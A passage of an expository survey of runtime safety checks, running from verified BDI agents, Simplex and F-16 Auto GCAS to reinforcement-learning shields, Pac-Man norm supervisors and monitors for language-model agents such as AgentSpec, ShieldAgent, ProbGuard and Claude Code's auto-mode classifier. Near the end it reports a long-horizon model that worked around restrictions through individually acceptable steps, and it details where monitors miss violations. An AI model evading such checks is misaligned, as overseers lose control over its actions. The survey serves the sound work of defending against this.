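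It is also unclear when the agent can go back to relying on the proof. Even after the driver lifts off the accelerator and the observations fit the assumptions again, the agent may hold a combination of beliefs and intentions that never came up in AJPF's search. In that case, the proof does not cover what the agent does next. Restarting the agent in a state that the search did cover would solve this, if the car can safely run without the agent for a moment.

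### Writing the plans by hand

AJPF needs an agent program to search, and a person usually writes every plan in a BDI agent's program. The Curiosity agent has 15 plans, 11 of which take it around its route. Adding a fifth waypoint would require two more plans, a change to an existing one and a new proof.

A successful proof can also cover very few situations. Fernandes and colleagues wrote an agent for a simulated taxi that, when it cannot avoid a crash, should hit whatever will damage it least. AJPF searched 25,465 states and confirmed that the taxi chooses a low-damage obstacle if there is one, and otherwise a moderate one. But the search covered only one ride on a small grid, with the taxi starting between three obstacles in fixed positions.

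This amount of work is easier to justify where the tasks are few and mistakes have serious consequences. In *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) propose a design, which nobody had yet built, for a BDI agent controlling a rover that inspects a nuclear waste store. The rover would patrol waypoints among steel drums of low-level waste and take radiation readings. It has to keep a set distance from the drums and avoid high-radiation areas if it can. Engineers would write the agent's plans in advance and verify them with AJPF, and would use machine learning only for narrower functions such as recognising objects in images.

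The agent's stored reasons would also let it answer an inspector's questions, such as why the rover can't go to a certain waypoint. The agent would try out the instruction without moving, find that the waypoint is too close to a drum, and report that as the reason. Unlike the reasoning that a language model writes out, this answer would come from the same beliefs and plans that control the rover. The inspector could use these questions to test safety rules before anyone attached the software to a robot.

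### Learned perception

If machine learning is used only for perception, the agent's decisions can still be verified by proof, but much of the risk then lies in the agent's beliefs, which may be false. In the cruise control, an abstraction engine turns sensor readings into beliefs such as "safe". In other systems, an image classifier may supply them.

The monitor receives the same statements as the agent, so a false statement can cause both to err. If a camera misses a stopped lorry and the abstraction engine still reports "safe", the agent accelerates and the monitor detects no mismatch.

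Engineers can narrow this gap by giving the monitor a second source of evidence. They could, for instance, use a "when" constraint to require that the camera report a clear road only while the radar does too. The monitor would then report a mismatch if the camera missed a lorry that the radar had detected, but not if both missed it. Ferrando and colleagues plan something similar for remote patient monitoring. A proof that the system follows medical guidelines would assume that its sensors stay within a certain range, and a monitor would check that they do.

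A person can sometimes supply the second source. In Luckcuck and colleagues' example, the nuclear rover abandons one waypoint for another because it believes an obstacle is in the way. When the operator asks why, the rover could show the camera image with its answer, so the operator could check whether anything was there.

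## Shields and norm checkers for learned policies

AJPF needs a program of written plans to search, which a learned policy does not have. Engineers can instead leave the policy unverified and add a component that limits what it can do. That component needs the proposed action and the state of the world, but not how the policy chose the action.

### A simple backup for a complex controller

Lui Sha's "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001) describes the Simplex architecture, in which a verified backup can take over from a complex controller. Crenshaw (2008) summarises the design as combining two algorithms to get the safety of one and the features of the other.

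Sorting a list is an easy case for a runtime monitor. A fast, complicated program sorts the list, and a checker confirms that the result is in order and contains the same items. If the check fails, a slow program that engineers have proved correct sorts the list again. The checker can wait until the fast program has finished, because a badly sorted list does no damage until somebody uses it. A crash can't be undone, so an aircraft's monitor has to hand over control while the backup can still recover the aircraft.

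Suppose a fighter jet is diving at 60 degrees and 300 metres per second. Its backup takes one second to roll the wings level, during which the jet drops 260 metres, and then pulls up at 5g. Gravity cancels about one of those five, which leaves roughly 40 metres per second squared to bend the flight path. The jet follows an arc with a radius of 300² / 40, or 2,250 metres, and descends half that distance, 1,125 metres, before it is level. The whole recovery uses about 1,385 metres of height, so the backup can save the jet at 1,500 metres above the ground but not at 1,300, even though the jet is then undamaged and still about five seconds from impact.

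*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* distinguishes the states that satisfy a safety constraint now from the smaller set in which the controller can keep satisfying it forever. At 1,300 metres, the jet still satisfies the constraint, but the controller can no longer keep it from violating the constraint later. The monitor has to switch to the backup at the edge of the smaller set. The position of that edge depends on the backup, so the monitor could switch later if the backup could pull harder.

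American F-16s carry a system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), although the complex controller it guards against is a human pilot. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* explains that the system predicts collisions from navigation data, the aircraft's performance and a digital terrain map. At the last moment, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g, unless the pilot overrides it. Fighter pilots often dive at the ground on purpose, so Air Combat Command requires the system to activate only when necessary to prevent a collision.

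In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn of nearly 9g. His aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots since late 2014, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. The laboratory also claims that the system can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 deaths caused by flying a working aircraft into the ground, which account for three-quarters of F-16 fatalities. Both organisations helped develop the system. A full evaluation would also need the number of unnecessary activations. But the Arizona case is hard to dispute, because the pilot was unconscious.

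The backup needs reliable inputs to work. After an F-16 crashed in Taiwan in January 2026, a former instructor quoted in NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) pointed out that Auto GCAS cannot act if the mission computer that supplies its data has failed.

The same structure suits learned controllers because engineers can retrain the policy without verifying the monitor and backup again. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* describes early work on monitoring a neural network that keeps an aircraft on the centreline. Newer designs avoid an abrupt switch by using control barrier functions, which change the controller's command smoothly and only as much as safety requires. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) applies them to an experimental F-16.

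### Computing a shield

A Simplex monitor needs a backup that somebody has already designed. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) instead compute the safe responses automatically from a safety specification and a rough model of the environment. The resulting shield blocks only actions after which the environment could force a violation. They apply it to policies trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its choices to earn more reward.

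For example, suppose a delivery robot shares a corridor of five cells with an automatic cart. Cell 5 is a dead end, and cell 3 has an alcove that fits the robot but not the cart. On each turn the robot moves one cell or stays, then the cart moves one cell towards the dead end or stays. The specification is that the two never occupy the same cell.

The robot is in cell 3 and the cart is in cell 1. If the robot moves to cell 4, no collision can happen on this turn, since the cart can get no further than cell 2. But if the cart advances, the robot can no longer be sure of avoiding a collision. If the robot goes back for the alcove, the cart can enter cell 3 and hit it. If the robot stays in cell 4 or retreats to cell 5, the cart can follow it to the dead end. A governor that looks only one step ahead would allow the move to cell 4.

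The shield's designers find such traps by working backwards:

1. Start with every combination of positions in which the robot and the cart are in different places.
2. Delete each combination in which, whatever the robot does, the cart has a reply that leads out of the set.
3. Repeat step 2 until a pass deletes nothing.

The first pass deletes one combination, with the cart in cell 4 and the robot in cell 5. The second pass deletes the two combinations with the cart in cell 3 and the robot beyond it, because the cart can force the robot into the combination that the first pass deleted. The fifth pass deletes nothing.

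| | Robot in cell 3 | Robot in cell 4 | Robot in cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart in cell 1 | Safe | Safe | Lost |
| Cart in cell 2 | Safe | Lost | Lost |
| Cart in cell 3 | Collision | Lost | Lost |
| Cart in cell 4 | Safe | Collision | Lost |

While the robot runs, the shield only has to consult the table. When the robot is in cell 3 and the cart is in cell 1, the shield removes "right", because the cart's next move could produce a lost position, and "left", because the cart could also enter cell 2. The robot may stay where it is or enter the alcove.

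Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a system with a shield built this way never violates the specification as long as the environment behaves as the model allows. They also prove that the shield removes an action only if, in some environment that fits the model, taking it could lead to a violation that nothing afterwards could prevent.

The paper's example is a water tank that must stay above 0 and below 100 litres. Whenever the controller opens or closes the inlet valve, it has to leave the valve in that position for three seconds. Water can flow in at up to 2 litres per second, so opening the valve at 94 litres could bring the level to 100. The shield therefore blocks opening above 93. Water can drain at up to 1 litre per second, so the shield also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4. The algorithm derived both thresholds, which are not in the specification, from the flow rates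 and the three-second rule.

### Filtering and correcting

A shield can act before the policy chooses, by giving it a list of safe actions, or afterward, by replacing any unsafe choice.

| | Filter before the choice | Correct after the choice |
|---|---|---|
| What the policy has to support | A list of actions that changes at each step | Nothing special, so a finished policy will do |
| Who picks the safe action | The policy | The shield, unless the policy ranked several actions |
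| What the policy learns about an unsafe action | Nothing, because it never takes it | A penalty, or the reward that the replacement earned |

Filtering usually gives the policy more choice, since it can pick the best of the remaining actions. With correction, the shield may substitute an action that is safe but pointless. Having the policy rank its actions reduces this problem, because the shield then carries out the highest-ranked safe action.

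Alshiekh and colleagues tried their shields in four simulations. In two grid worlds, a robot had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting walls or a moving opponent, and in one of them without standing on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. Only the robots without a shield received negative rewards. In the grid with the opponent, a robot that ranked three actions and received no penalty for corrections found the best route, while robots that submitted a single action or received penalties found worse ones. In the bomb grid, a robot trained with heavy penalties instead of a shield never reached the maximum reward.

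A simulated car with a shield never hit a wall and learned faster than a car without one, which was still crashing at the end of training. In *Seaquest*, a submarine game, the shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out. The shield prevented every violation without changing the score. In a water-tank task, all the controllers found the best policy, but those with shields found it sooner.

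These experiments suggest that a shield need not reduce reward much, and may speed up learning by keeping the policy out of situations that would only teach it to avoid them. But they are an easy test of safety, because the shields had reliable information. The grid-world models were exact, and although the *Seaquest* policy had to work from images of the screen, its shield read the depth and oxygen directly from the game's memory instead of relying on gauges, as a real submarine's shield would have to.

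### A vegan Pac-Man

A shield enforces rules that a system can always follow. But many social and legal norms have exceptions or conflict with each other, and sometimes breaking one is unavoidable. In *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues built a filter for such norms and tested it on the arcade game Pac-Man.

Pac-Man earns 10 points for each food pellet he eats and 500 for clearing the maze. He loses a point at every step and 500 if a ghost catches him. After he eats a power pellet, the ghosts become "scared", and he can eat them for 200 points each. The researchers took an agent that had already learned to play for points and added one "vegan" norm, which forbids Pac-Man from eating ghosts.

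In the study's maze of 20 by 11 cells, with 97 food pellets and two ghosts, the norm against eating ghosts lowers the highest possible score from 2,170 to 1,370. Without the norm, Pac-Man could earn the other 800 points by eating both ghosts after each of the two power pellets, so training had rewarded the behavior that the norm forbids.

The supervisor uses a theorem prover for defeasible deontic logic. Deontic logic deals with obligations, prohibitions and permissions, and "defeasible" means that a rule's conclusion holds only if no stronger rule defeats it. A general ban on eating ghosts could thus give way to a specific permission to eat the orange one. Some of the rules say what is forbidden or required. Others say what counts as what, which connects an abstract word like "eat" to the five moves the agent can make. If Pac-Man is in column 2, row 3, and a scared ghost is directly north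 of him in row 4, the supervisor reasons as follows:

1. The ghost is within one cell of the square that Pac-Man would reach by moving north.
2. When a scared ghost is that close, moving north counts as eating it.
3. Eating ghosts is forbidden, so moving north is forbidden.

It removes "north" from the list, and the policy picks whichever remaining move has the highest expected score. The second rule is cautious because the ghosts move at random. It forbids any move that might end in eating a ghost, even if the ghost would probably have moved away.

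Designers can change the norms without retraining the agent. The researchers edited the rules to create a "vegetarian" version, in which only the blue ghost is off limits. They also used the supervisor's log to find situations in which Pac-Man broke the norm, and achieved full compliance in that version by adding norms for those situations. The log can show which rule removed a move, but not why the policy then chose west over south, because that choice still came from a learned formula for the expected score.

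Adding norms does not always prevent violations. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) recreates both versions of the game with a different logic program, training the agent on 250 games and testing it on 1,000. The paper adds a rule that Pac-Man must not stand still when a ghost could run into him, but notes that he may still eat one. The supervisor judges only the next move, so Pac-Man can comply at every step on his way into a corridor where ghosts then close in from both ends. A shield enforcing the ban on eating ghosts would look further ahead and might well keep him away from power pellets, since he can eat only scared ghosts.

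### When every move breaks a norm

In that corridor, going left, going right and standing still could all end with Pac-Man eating a ghost. If no move complies, the supervisor scores each possible move. It runs the theorem prover again as if the move were obligatory, then counts the norms that apply and subtracts those that the move defeats. It selects the move with the highest score.

This always produces an answer, but it counts every norm equally. A care robot would treat waking a resident and injuring her as one violation each. The result also depends on how the designers divided up the norms. If they split "do not harm the resident" into one rule about injury and another about distress, an action that causes both counts twice. ETHAN, the aircraft agent, avoids the first problem only because somebody ranked its concerns for it.

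Designers can also write down in advance what should happen after a violation. Logicians call such a norm a contrary-to-duty obligation: it takes effect only once someone has broken another norm. Suppose a robot must not enter a resident's bedroom without consent, and if it does enter, it must leave at the next step. In the temporal logic used for monitors, with "enter" for entering without consent, the two norms become:

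G(¬enter) ∧ G(enter → X leave)

The symbol ∧ means "and". A trace satisfies the formula only if the robot never enters, in which case the second half never applies. The formula therefore means the same as "never enter", and a shield computed from it would be identical to a shield for the first norm alone. If the robot enters the bedroom anyway, perhaps because its map is out of date, the formula is false whether the robot leaves at once or stays all night.

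The normative supervisor can avoid this because it derives the norms from the current facts at each step. If the robot is in the bedroom without consent, a rule can make "leave" obligatory, and the supervisor will remove every other action. The designers have to write that rule, and the robot has to detect where it is.

Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, handle contrary-to-duty obligations during training instead. Their agents learn to minimise penalties for violations. If the penalty is 10 for entering and another 5 for failing to leave, a robot that has already entered still gets a smaller total penalty by leaving. The designer again has to choose the numbers. Penalties also only influence what a policy learns, whereas a filter blocks the action. The objection in the 2021 paper, that training with rewards and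 penalties does not guarantee the desired behaviour, applies here too.

### Wrong models and large ones

A shield's proof holds only if the environment behaves as the model allows. In the corridor, once the cart has passed the alcove and reached cell 4, the shield lets the robot wait in cell 3 because the model rules out the cart reversing. If the cart can reverse, it could hit the robot there, and only the alcove would be safe.

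In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, the shield stops protecting the system once the environment does something that the model rules out, which users might not expect. The shield only has to work in environments that fit the model, so the game counts as won and the shield permits every action from then on. Ferrando and colleagues' monitor for environment assumptions could report the mismatch and trigger a simple backup, such as stopping.

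Designers can make surprises rarer by using a model that allows more behaviour, but the shield then has to block more actions. If the model allowed the cart to move either way, or two cells at a time, the robot would have fewer places to work.

The size of the model is another limit. The shield combines the states of the specification with the states of the model, and each moving object multiplies the total. In a grid of 15 by 9 cells, a robot and one opponent can be in 18,225 combinations of positions if each can be anywhere. With four opponents, there are about 45 billion. Designers can often leave out most of the world, as in *Seaquest*, where the shield needed the depth, the oxygen and the number of divers but not the enemies. This works only if the safety rule doesn't depend on what they leave out. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) moves the computation to runtime.

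The supervisor has a milder version of the same problem because it runs a theorem prover before every move. Neufeld and colleagues found it faster to regenerate the rules about positions whenever the facts changed than to load every possible rule at the start.

### Accepting some risk

Preparing for the worst case can also be needlessly strict. If the cart advances on only one turn in ten, the robot in cell 3 could move to cell 4 and come straight back with a 1 per cent risk of a collision, because the two would collide only if the cart advanced on both turns. A probabilistic shield allows an action if the risk stays below a threshold. It would allow this trip with a threshold of 2 per cent but block it with a threshold of 0.5 per cent.

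A risk threshold for single actions can be misleading, because the risks add up. If a robot has a 1 per cent chance of a collision on each trip, independent of its other trips, it has about a 63 per cent chance of at least one collision in a hundred trips.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents software that makes such shields much easier to build. A single command generates the model from a simulated grid world, and the software computes the shield once, before training. The researchers compared training under shields with different thresholds to training without a shield, averaging five runs for each. In one world, the agent crosses slippery ground beside lava, and the shield uses the lowest achievable probability of falling in. In the other, an adversary hunts the agent. The researchers explain that a shield computed for the worst-case adversary lets the agent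 focus on learning its task, rather than on learning to avoid capture by trial and error.

Users of this software don't have to write or even inspect the model. That is reasonable for a grid world, where the command can copy the exact rules from the simulator. A hospital corridor has no simulator with exact rules to copy, so an engineer has to estimate how often the cart moves. If the estimate is one turn in ten but the true figure is three in ten, the risk of the trip is 9 per cent, not 1.

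*Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) addresses cases where nobody can write a model. A model learned from the system's own runs can replace a handwritten one, but it may omit anything that has not happened yet. Rare events are often the reason for having a shield, and they are the hardest to learn. For example, if the cart has never advanced past cell 2 during training, a learned model could treat cells 4 and 5 as permanently safe.

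### Policies that rely on their shields

Training with a shield can produce a policy that is dangerous without one. Suppose the corridor robot keeps choosing "right" and the shield keeps changing this to "stay". If the learning algorithm credits "right" with the reward for staying, nothing in training discourages that choice. Alshiekh and colleagues accept this because the shield replaces every unsafe choice with a safe one, but the shield then has to stay on after training. They add that penalising the choices that the shield corrects does not guarantee that the final policy will avoid them.

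Filtering has a similar effect. A policy that never gets to try an unsafe action learns nothing about the consequences, so its estimate of that action's value stays at its initial value. If a company later moves the policy to a robot with a different shield, or switches the shield off to save computing time, the policy will have had no training to avoid the dead end.

The argument for separating a checker from a complex controller is that the two would rarely fail together. Training the policy to rely on the shield weakens that argument, because a broken shield then makes an accident much more likely. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* advises engineers to use such mechanisms to add to their confidence in safety, not to replace confidence in the main controller.

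One remedy is to teach the policy the norms as well. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) uses the normative supervisor during training, so the agent learns from its verdicts. In the test games, the supervisor can be switched on to check moves or left off. The learning method could not handle the full Pac-Man maze, so the agent played on a 5-by-3 grid with one ghost. Engineers can likewise measure how far a policy relies on its shield by switching the shield off in simulation and counting the violations.

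## Runtime rules for language-model agents

The Pac-Man supervisor had only five moves to judge. A language-model agent acts through tools such as a shell, a browser or a robot interface, and it can write any command those tools accept, including ones it should not send. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent that cancels a non-refundable booking. Company policy forbids this, but the policy is only a document that the model is instructed to follow. The booking tool checks that the request is well formed and carries it out without reporting an error.

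### One rule in AgentSpec

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, introduced a small language for checking an agent's actions before they reach the tool. Each rule has a trigger, one or more conditions and an enforcement action. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to tidy up a project folder, but wants to approve any deletion outside it. The rule could look like this, where "!" means "not":

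```
rule @approve_outside_delete
trigger delete_file
check !is_inside_workspace
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The agent repeatedly plans an action, carries it out and reads the result. AgentSpec interrupts this loop just before the agent acts. If the agent tries to delete an old log from the project folder, the condition is false and the deletion goes ahead. If it tries to delete photos from the programmer's home folder, the condition is true, so the agent has to wait for an answer, and a refusal ends the task.

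The programmer could choose a different enforcement action. "Stop" ends the task without asking, which suits an agent that runs overnight. "Invoke action" runs a step the programmer chose in advance, such as moving the file to a recycle bin. "Self-examine" shows the model which rule it is about to break and has it plan again. This is the weakest option because it relies on the model's own judgement, which the rule was meant to check.

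The rule is short because most of its logic is in a Python function, "is_inside_workspace". Someone has to write that function, and AgentSpec does not check that it returns the right answer. Schneider described the same labelling problem for "send".

### Tests on code, robots and cars

Wang and colleagues first tried hand-written rules on a coding agent. They used 750 risky instructions, 30 for each of 25 kinds of risk, and wrote rules for each kind. They reported that the agent tried to run a program in 422 cases and that the rules flagged 333 of those programs. The researchers then acted as the user, examined each flagged program, and let 58 run because those programs were harmless.

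The paper claims that AgentSpec prevents over 90 per cent of unsafe executions, but its rules flagged only 333 of 422 programs, or 79 per cent. For two kinds of risk, the agent wrote 28 and 30 programs that did not contain the bug in the instructions, so the rules had nothing to catch. Excluding these 58 programs, the rules flagged 333 of 364, or 91 per cent. Of the 31 they missed, 22 involved side channels, which are indirect leaks of information.

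About one in six flagged programs was a false alarm. But every instruction in the collection was risky, so the test does not measure how often the rules would interrupt ordinary programming.

The second test used a simulated household robot and 250 risky tasks. Without rules, the robot completed as many as 79 per cent of the tasks in one category, breaking and dropping things. With 12 rules, it completed none of the risky tasks. One rule, which covered 96 of them, let the robot pour liquid only on items from a list of things that may get wet. The success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.62 to 54.26 per cent, so the robot completed about 7 per cent fewer safe tasks with the rules than without them.

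In the third test, a simulated car obeyed the law in all eight scenarios. This is weaker evidence because the rules and the scenarios came from the same earlier project, and the car's software is not a language model. The test mainly shows that AgentSpec can express traffic rules.

Checking the conditions took 1 to 3 milliseconds on average, while the agents took about 10 to 25 seconds to run. These figures exclude the time a user takes to answer.

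### Rules written by a model

Writing rules by hand is slow, so Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model write them. They gave it a few sample rules and, for the first two agents, a tenth of the risky cases as examples.

| Agent | Hand-written rules | Rules written by o1 | A failure of o1's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Flagged 333 of 422 programs | Caught 87 per cent of risky code | Protected only the sensitive files in its examples |
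| Household robot | Stopped every hazardous task | Caught 71 per cent of unsafe cases | Did not recognise that a kettle full of wine is unsafe to heat |
| Car | Lawful in 8 of 8 scenarios | Lawful in 5 of 8 | Limited speed in bad weather only in the fast lane |

The paper gives a more favourable figure for the household robot, 95.56 per cent. It calls this precision in one place and the share of risky cases that the rules stopped in another. The figure must be precision, the share of interventions that were correct, because the rules missed 29 per cent of the unsafe cases.

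Some of o1's rules were too broad. One banned all pouring, so the robot could not water a houseplant. Another made the car stop abruptly whenever it detected an obstacle within five metres, while the hand-written version adjusted the car's following and overtaking distances. A reviewer who reads the rules before use could catch mistakes like these fairly easily. The missing kettle is harder to spot because the reviewer has to think of kettles first.

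### Compiling a policy document

Many organisations already have written rules. *ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) uses GPT-4o to extract individual policies from documents such as company handbooks and turn them into temporal logic. It then splits vague rules into ones with observable conditions, merges duplicates, and groups the results by action. When an agent is about to delete data, the system checks only the rules that concern deletion.

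At runtime, a second agent uses tools and other models to decide whether each condition is true, for example whether the user has confirmed the deletion. It then runs code that checks each rule. Breaking a rule may not block the action, because each rule has a weight that the system learned from labelled examples. The system scores two situations that differ only in whether the agent acts. Each score is *e^w*, where *w* is the total weight of the rules obeyed in that situation, and the scores determine the probabilities of the two situations.

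Suppose only one rule matters and acting would break it. With a weight of 2, the scores are 1 for acting and 7.4 for not acting, which become probabilities of 0.12 and 0.88 when scaled to add up to 1. The probability for acting is 0.76 lower, so the system blocks the action. With a weight of 0.1, it is only 0.05 lower, and a system that tolerates a difference of 0.1 lets the agent break the rule. Chen and colleagues accept this because some of the extracted rules are wrong, and strictly enforcing all of them could cause many false alarms.

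The researchers tested ShieldAgent on their own collection of recorded web sessions, including some in which attackers had manipulated the agent. It classified about 91 per cent correctly, with a false-alarm rate of 4.8 per cent. GPT-4o, given only the policy and the recording, classified about 75 per cent correctly. ShieldAgent took 31 to 34 seconds per recording, and GPT-4o took 6 to 7.

The results in live use were less impressive. On tasks in GitLab, a website for managing code, the share of completed tasks that complied with policy rose from 22.8 to 50.7 per cent, but the agent still broke a policy in about half of the tasks it completed.

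ShieldAgent uses language models to write the rules in advance and to help supply the facts, so its formal verification covers only the step that applies the rules to the facts. *NOMOS* (2026) removes the model from the decision at runtime. It compiles written policies into gates that allow or block a call within microseconds, using only facts from tool results and the user's messages. If an agent claims that a customer has confirmed a payment, the gate ignores the claim and checks what the customer wrote.

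### Harmless steps in a harmful sequence

Suppose a shop requires approval for refunds above $100, and its agent refunds $60 three times on the same order. A rule that checks each refund separately would allow all three. A monitor that keeps a running total for each order would stop the second. In other cases, the sequence of actions matters. Reading a patient's file and emailing a supplier may both be routine, but an email sent after reading the file could leak its contents.

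AgentSpec can partly handle such cases, because its conditions can read the history of the task as well as the proposed action. For example, a programmer could write a Python function that adds up the refunds. But the language has no operators for time, so programmers have to write their own code to track earlier events, and the methods for analysing temporal logic do not apply to their rules. *AgentLTL* (2026) instead states its constraints on tool calls in temporal logic.

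Several other systems from 2026 also check sequences:

- *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) records which messages, calls and results led to which others. A rule can then require an approval in the history of a particular call, so an unrelated approval earlier in the day does not count.
- *MENTOR* (2026) can require an agent to do something before it finishes. A check that only blocks forbidden calls cannot enforce this, because the violation is a call that never happens. When MENTOR blocks a call, it also suggests a permitted one.
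- *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) separates what the agent must guarantee from what it may assume about its environment, much as Ferrando and colleagues did for BDI agents.

It is too early to say which of these designs works best. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that AgentSpec has appeared at a peer-reviewed conference, but gives limited weight to the results of several newer systems because of their publication status. The designs are also hard to test. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) examines whether existing security benchmarks contain enough information to evaluate rules about sequences, and concludes that such rules need reliable records of where each piece of data came from.

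*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model, designed to work alone for very long periods, that sometimes worked around restrictions during internal use. Its steps could each look acceptable while leading to a result that nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused access to the model, trained it to remember instructions better over long sessions, and added a monitor that watches the whole session for signs that the model is bypassing a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if it was a false alarm.

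OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. Outsiders cannot work out how reliable the monitor is, because OpenAI published no counts or false-alarm rates and the model did not necessarily attempt the same thing in each replay. The monitor's main advantage over an earlier system is that it works while a session is still running. The earlier monitor, described by Tarre (2026) in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reviewed sessions only after they had ended, too late to prevent anything.

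An agent can also follow every rule about sequences of actions and still act without good grounds. *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* (2026) describes a check on whether a coding agent has made the observations that would justify an edit. This comes closer than the other systems to checking the agent's reasons, but it establishes only that the agent had the evidence, not that the agent used it.

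### Predicting a violation

A monitor for a rule with a deadline might not report a violation until the deadline passes. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely a violation is so that it can intervene earlier. The paper's example is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. ProbGuard describes each situation with a few true-or-false facts, counts how often one situation followed another in recorded runs, and treats those frequencies as probabilities.

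Suppose that when the stove is on and the robot is in the kitchen, the robot next switches the stove off 80 per cent of the time, which ends the danger, and leaves the kitchen 20 per cent of the time. Once outside, it comes back in time 70 per cent of the time and stays away too long 30 per cent of the time. Let *k* be the probability of staying safe from inside the kitchen and *a* the probability from outside. Then:

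*k* = 0.8 + 0.2*a*

*a* = 0.7*k*

Solving these gives *k* = 0.93 and *a* = 0.65. If the monitor intervenes whenever the probability of staying safe is below 0.7, it intervenes when the robot leaves the kitchen. With a threshold of 0.95, it intervenes as soon as the stove is on, so the robot can hardly cook.

The experiments with a simulated household agent show the same trade-off. ProbGuard either stopped the agent or added a warning to its prompt:

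| Response | Unsafe | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop if the probability is below 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop if it is below 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn if it is below 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

The strictest setting prevented most of the unsafe behaviour, but also most of the work. Warnings preserved about 80 per cent of the completed tasks but allowed more unsafe behaviour, because the agent still chose its own actions.

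The researchers also tested ProbGuard on simulated driving. With a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms on safe drives and warned of violations between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead, depending on the scenario. A warning 0.01 seconds ahead is too late to be useful. The paper also reports a warning 38.66 seconds ahead, but this needed a threshold of 0.7, at which the false-alarm rate on safe drives was 100 per cent.

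The probabilities are uncertain because the researchers used only 30 recorded runs per scenario or task. By their analysis, they would need at least 185 runs for driving and 530 for household tasks to get estimates within 10 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence. The method also assumes that the future depends only on the current facts, not on how the agent got there. If those facts leave out that somebody has just called the robot to the front door, the estimate will not account for it.

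### Effects that a rule does not name

Tool calls are open-ended, so an agent can cause the effect a rule is meant to prevent in a way the rule does not cover. *ActPlane* (2026) therefore puts the check in the operating system, below the level of individual tool calls. In its tests, this caught 77.2 per cent of violations, while three alternatives, including pattern-matching rules of the kind used in AgentSpec, caught 34 to 40 per cent. The size of the gap is uncertain because ActPlane's designers ran the comparison and a language model graded the results. The operating system also cannot check rules that depend on facts outside it. For example, it can detect that a program opened a customer's file, but not whether the customer agreed.

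*Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) studies actions that break company policy but look proper to the agent because it cannot see a deciding fact. For example, an agent might send a document to a contractor whose contract ended yesterday. Rewording the rule does not help unless the checker can look up the contract. These cases are also hard to grade. When Wu and Gong reviewed 600 recorded runs by hand, they changed 32 of the original labels.

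### A language model as judge

A language model can judge an action that no rule describes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this approach in the company's coding agent. Edits inside the project folder go ahead without a check. Shell commands and file operations outside the folder go to a classifier, which is a language model. A quick first pass errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second pass reconsiders the actions it flagged. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot persuade it to approve an action.

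The AgentSpec rule for deletions requires the user's confirmation every time, whereas the classifier estimates whether the user has already agreed. Suppose a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate versions of the code), and the agent prepares to delete the copies on a shared server. The classifier should block this, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. No one could write a rule for every such misunderstanding.

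However, nobody can prove that the classifier will decide correctly. In Anthropic's tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees and missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent.

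Asking users to approve each action may stop fewer dangerous commands than using a classifier. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it, while the classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

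Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers were not working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful than a programmer with years of work stored on the machine. Even so, the gap is large enough to raise doubts about any rule that ends by asking the user. In the AgentSpec test on risky code, researchers acted as the users and studied each program closely, and a tired programmer would probably have approved far more than 58.

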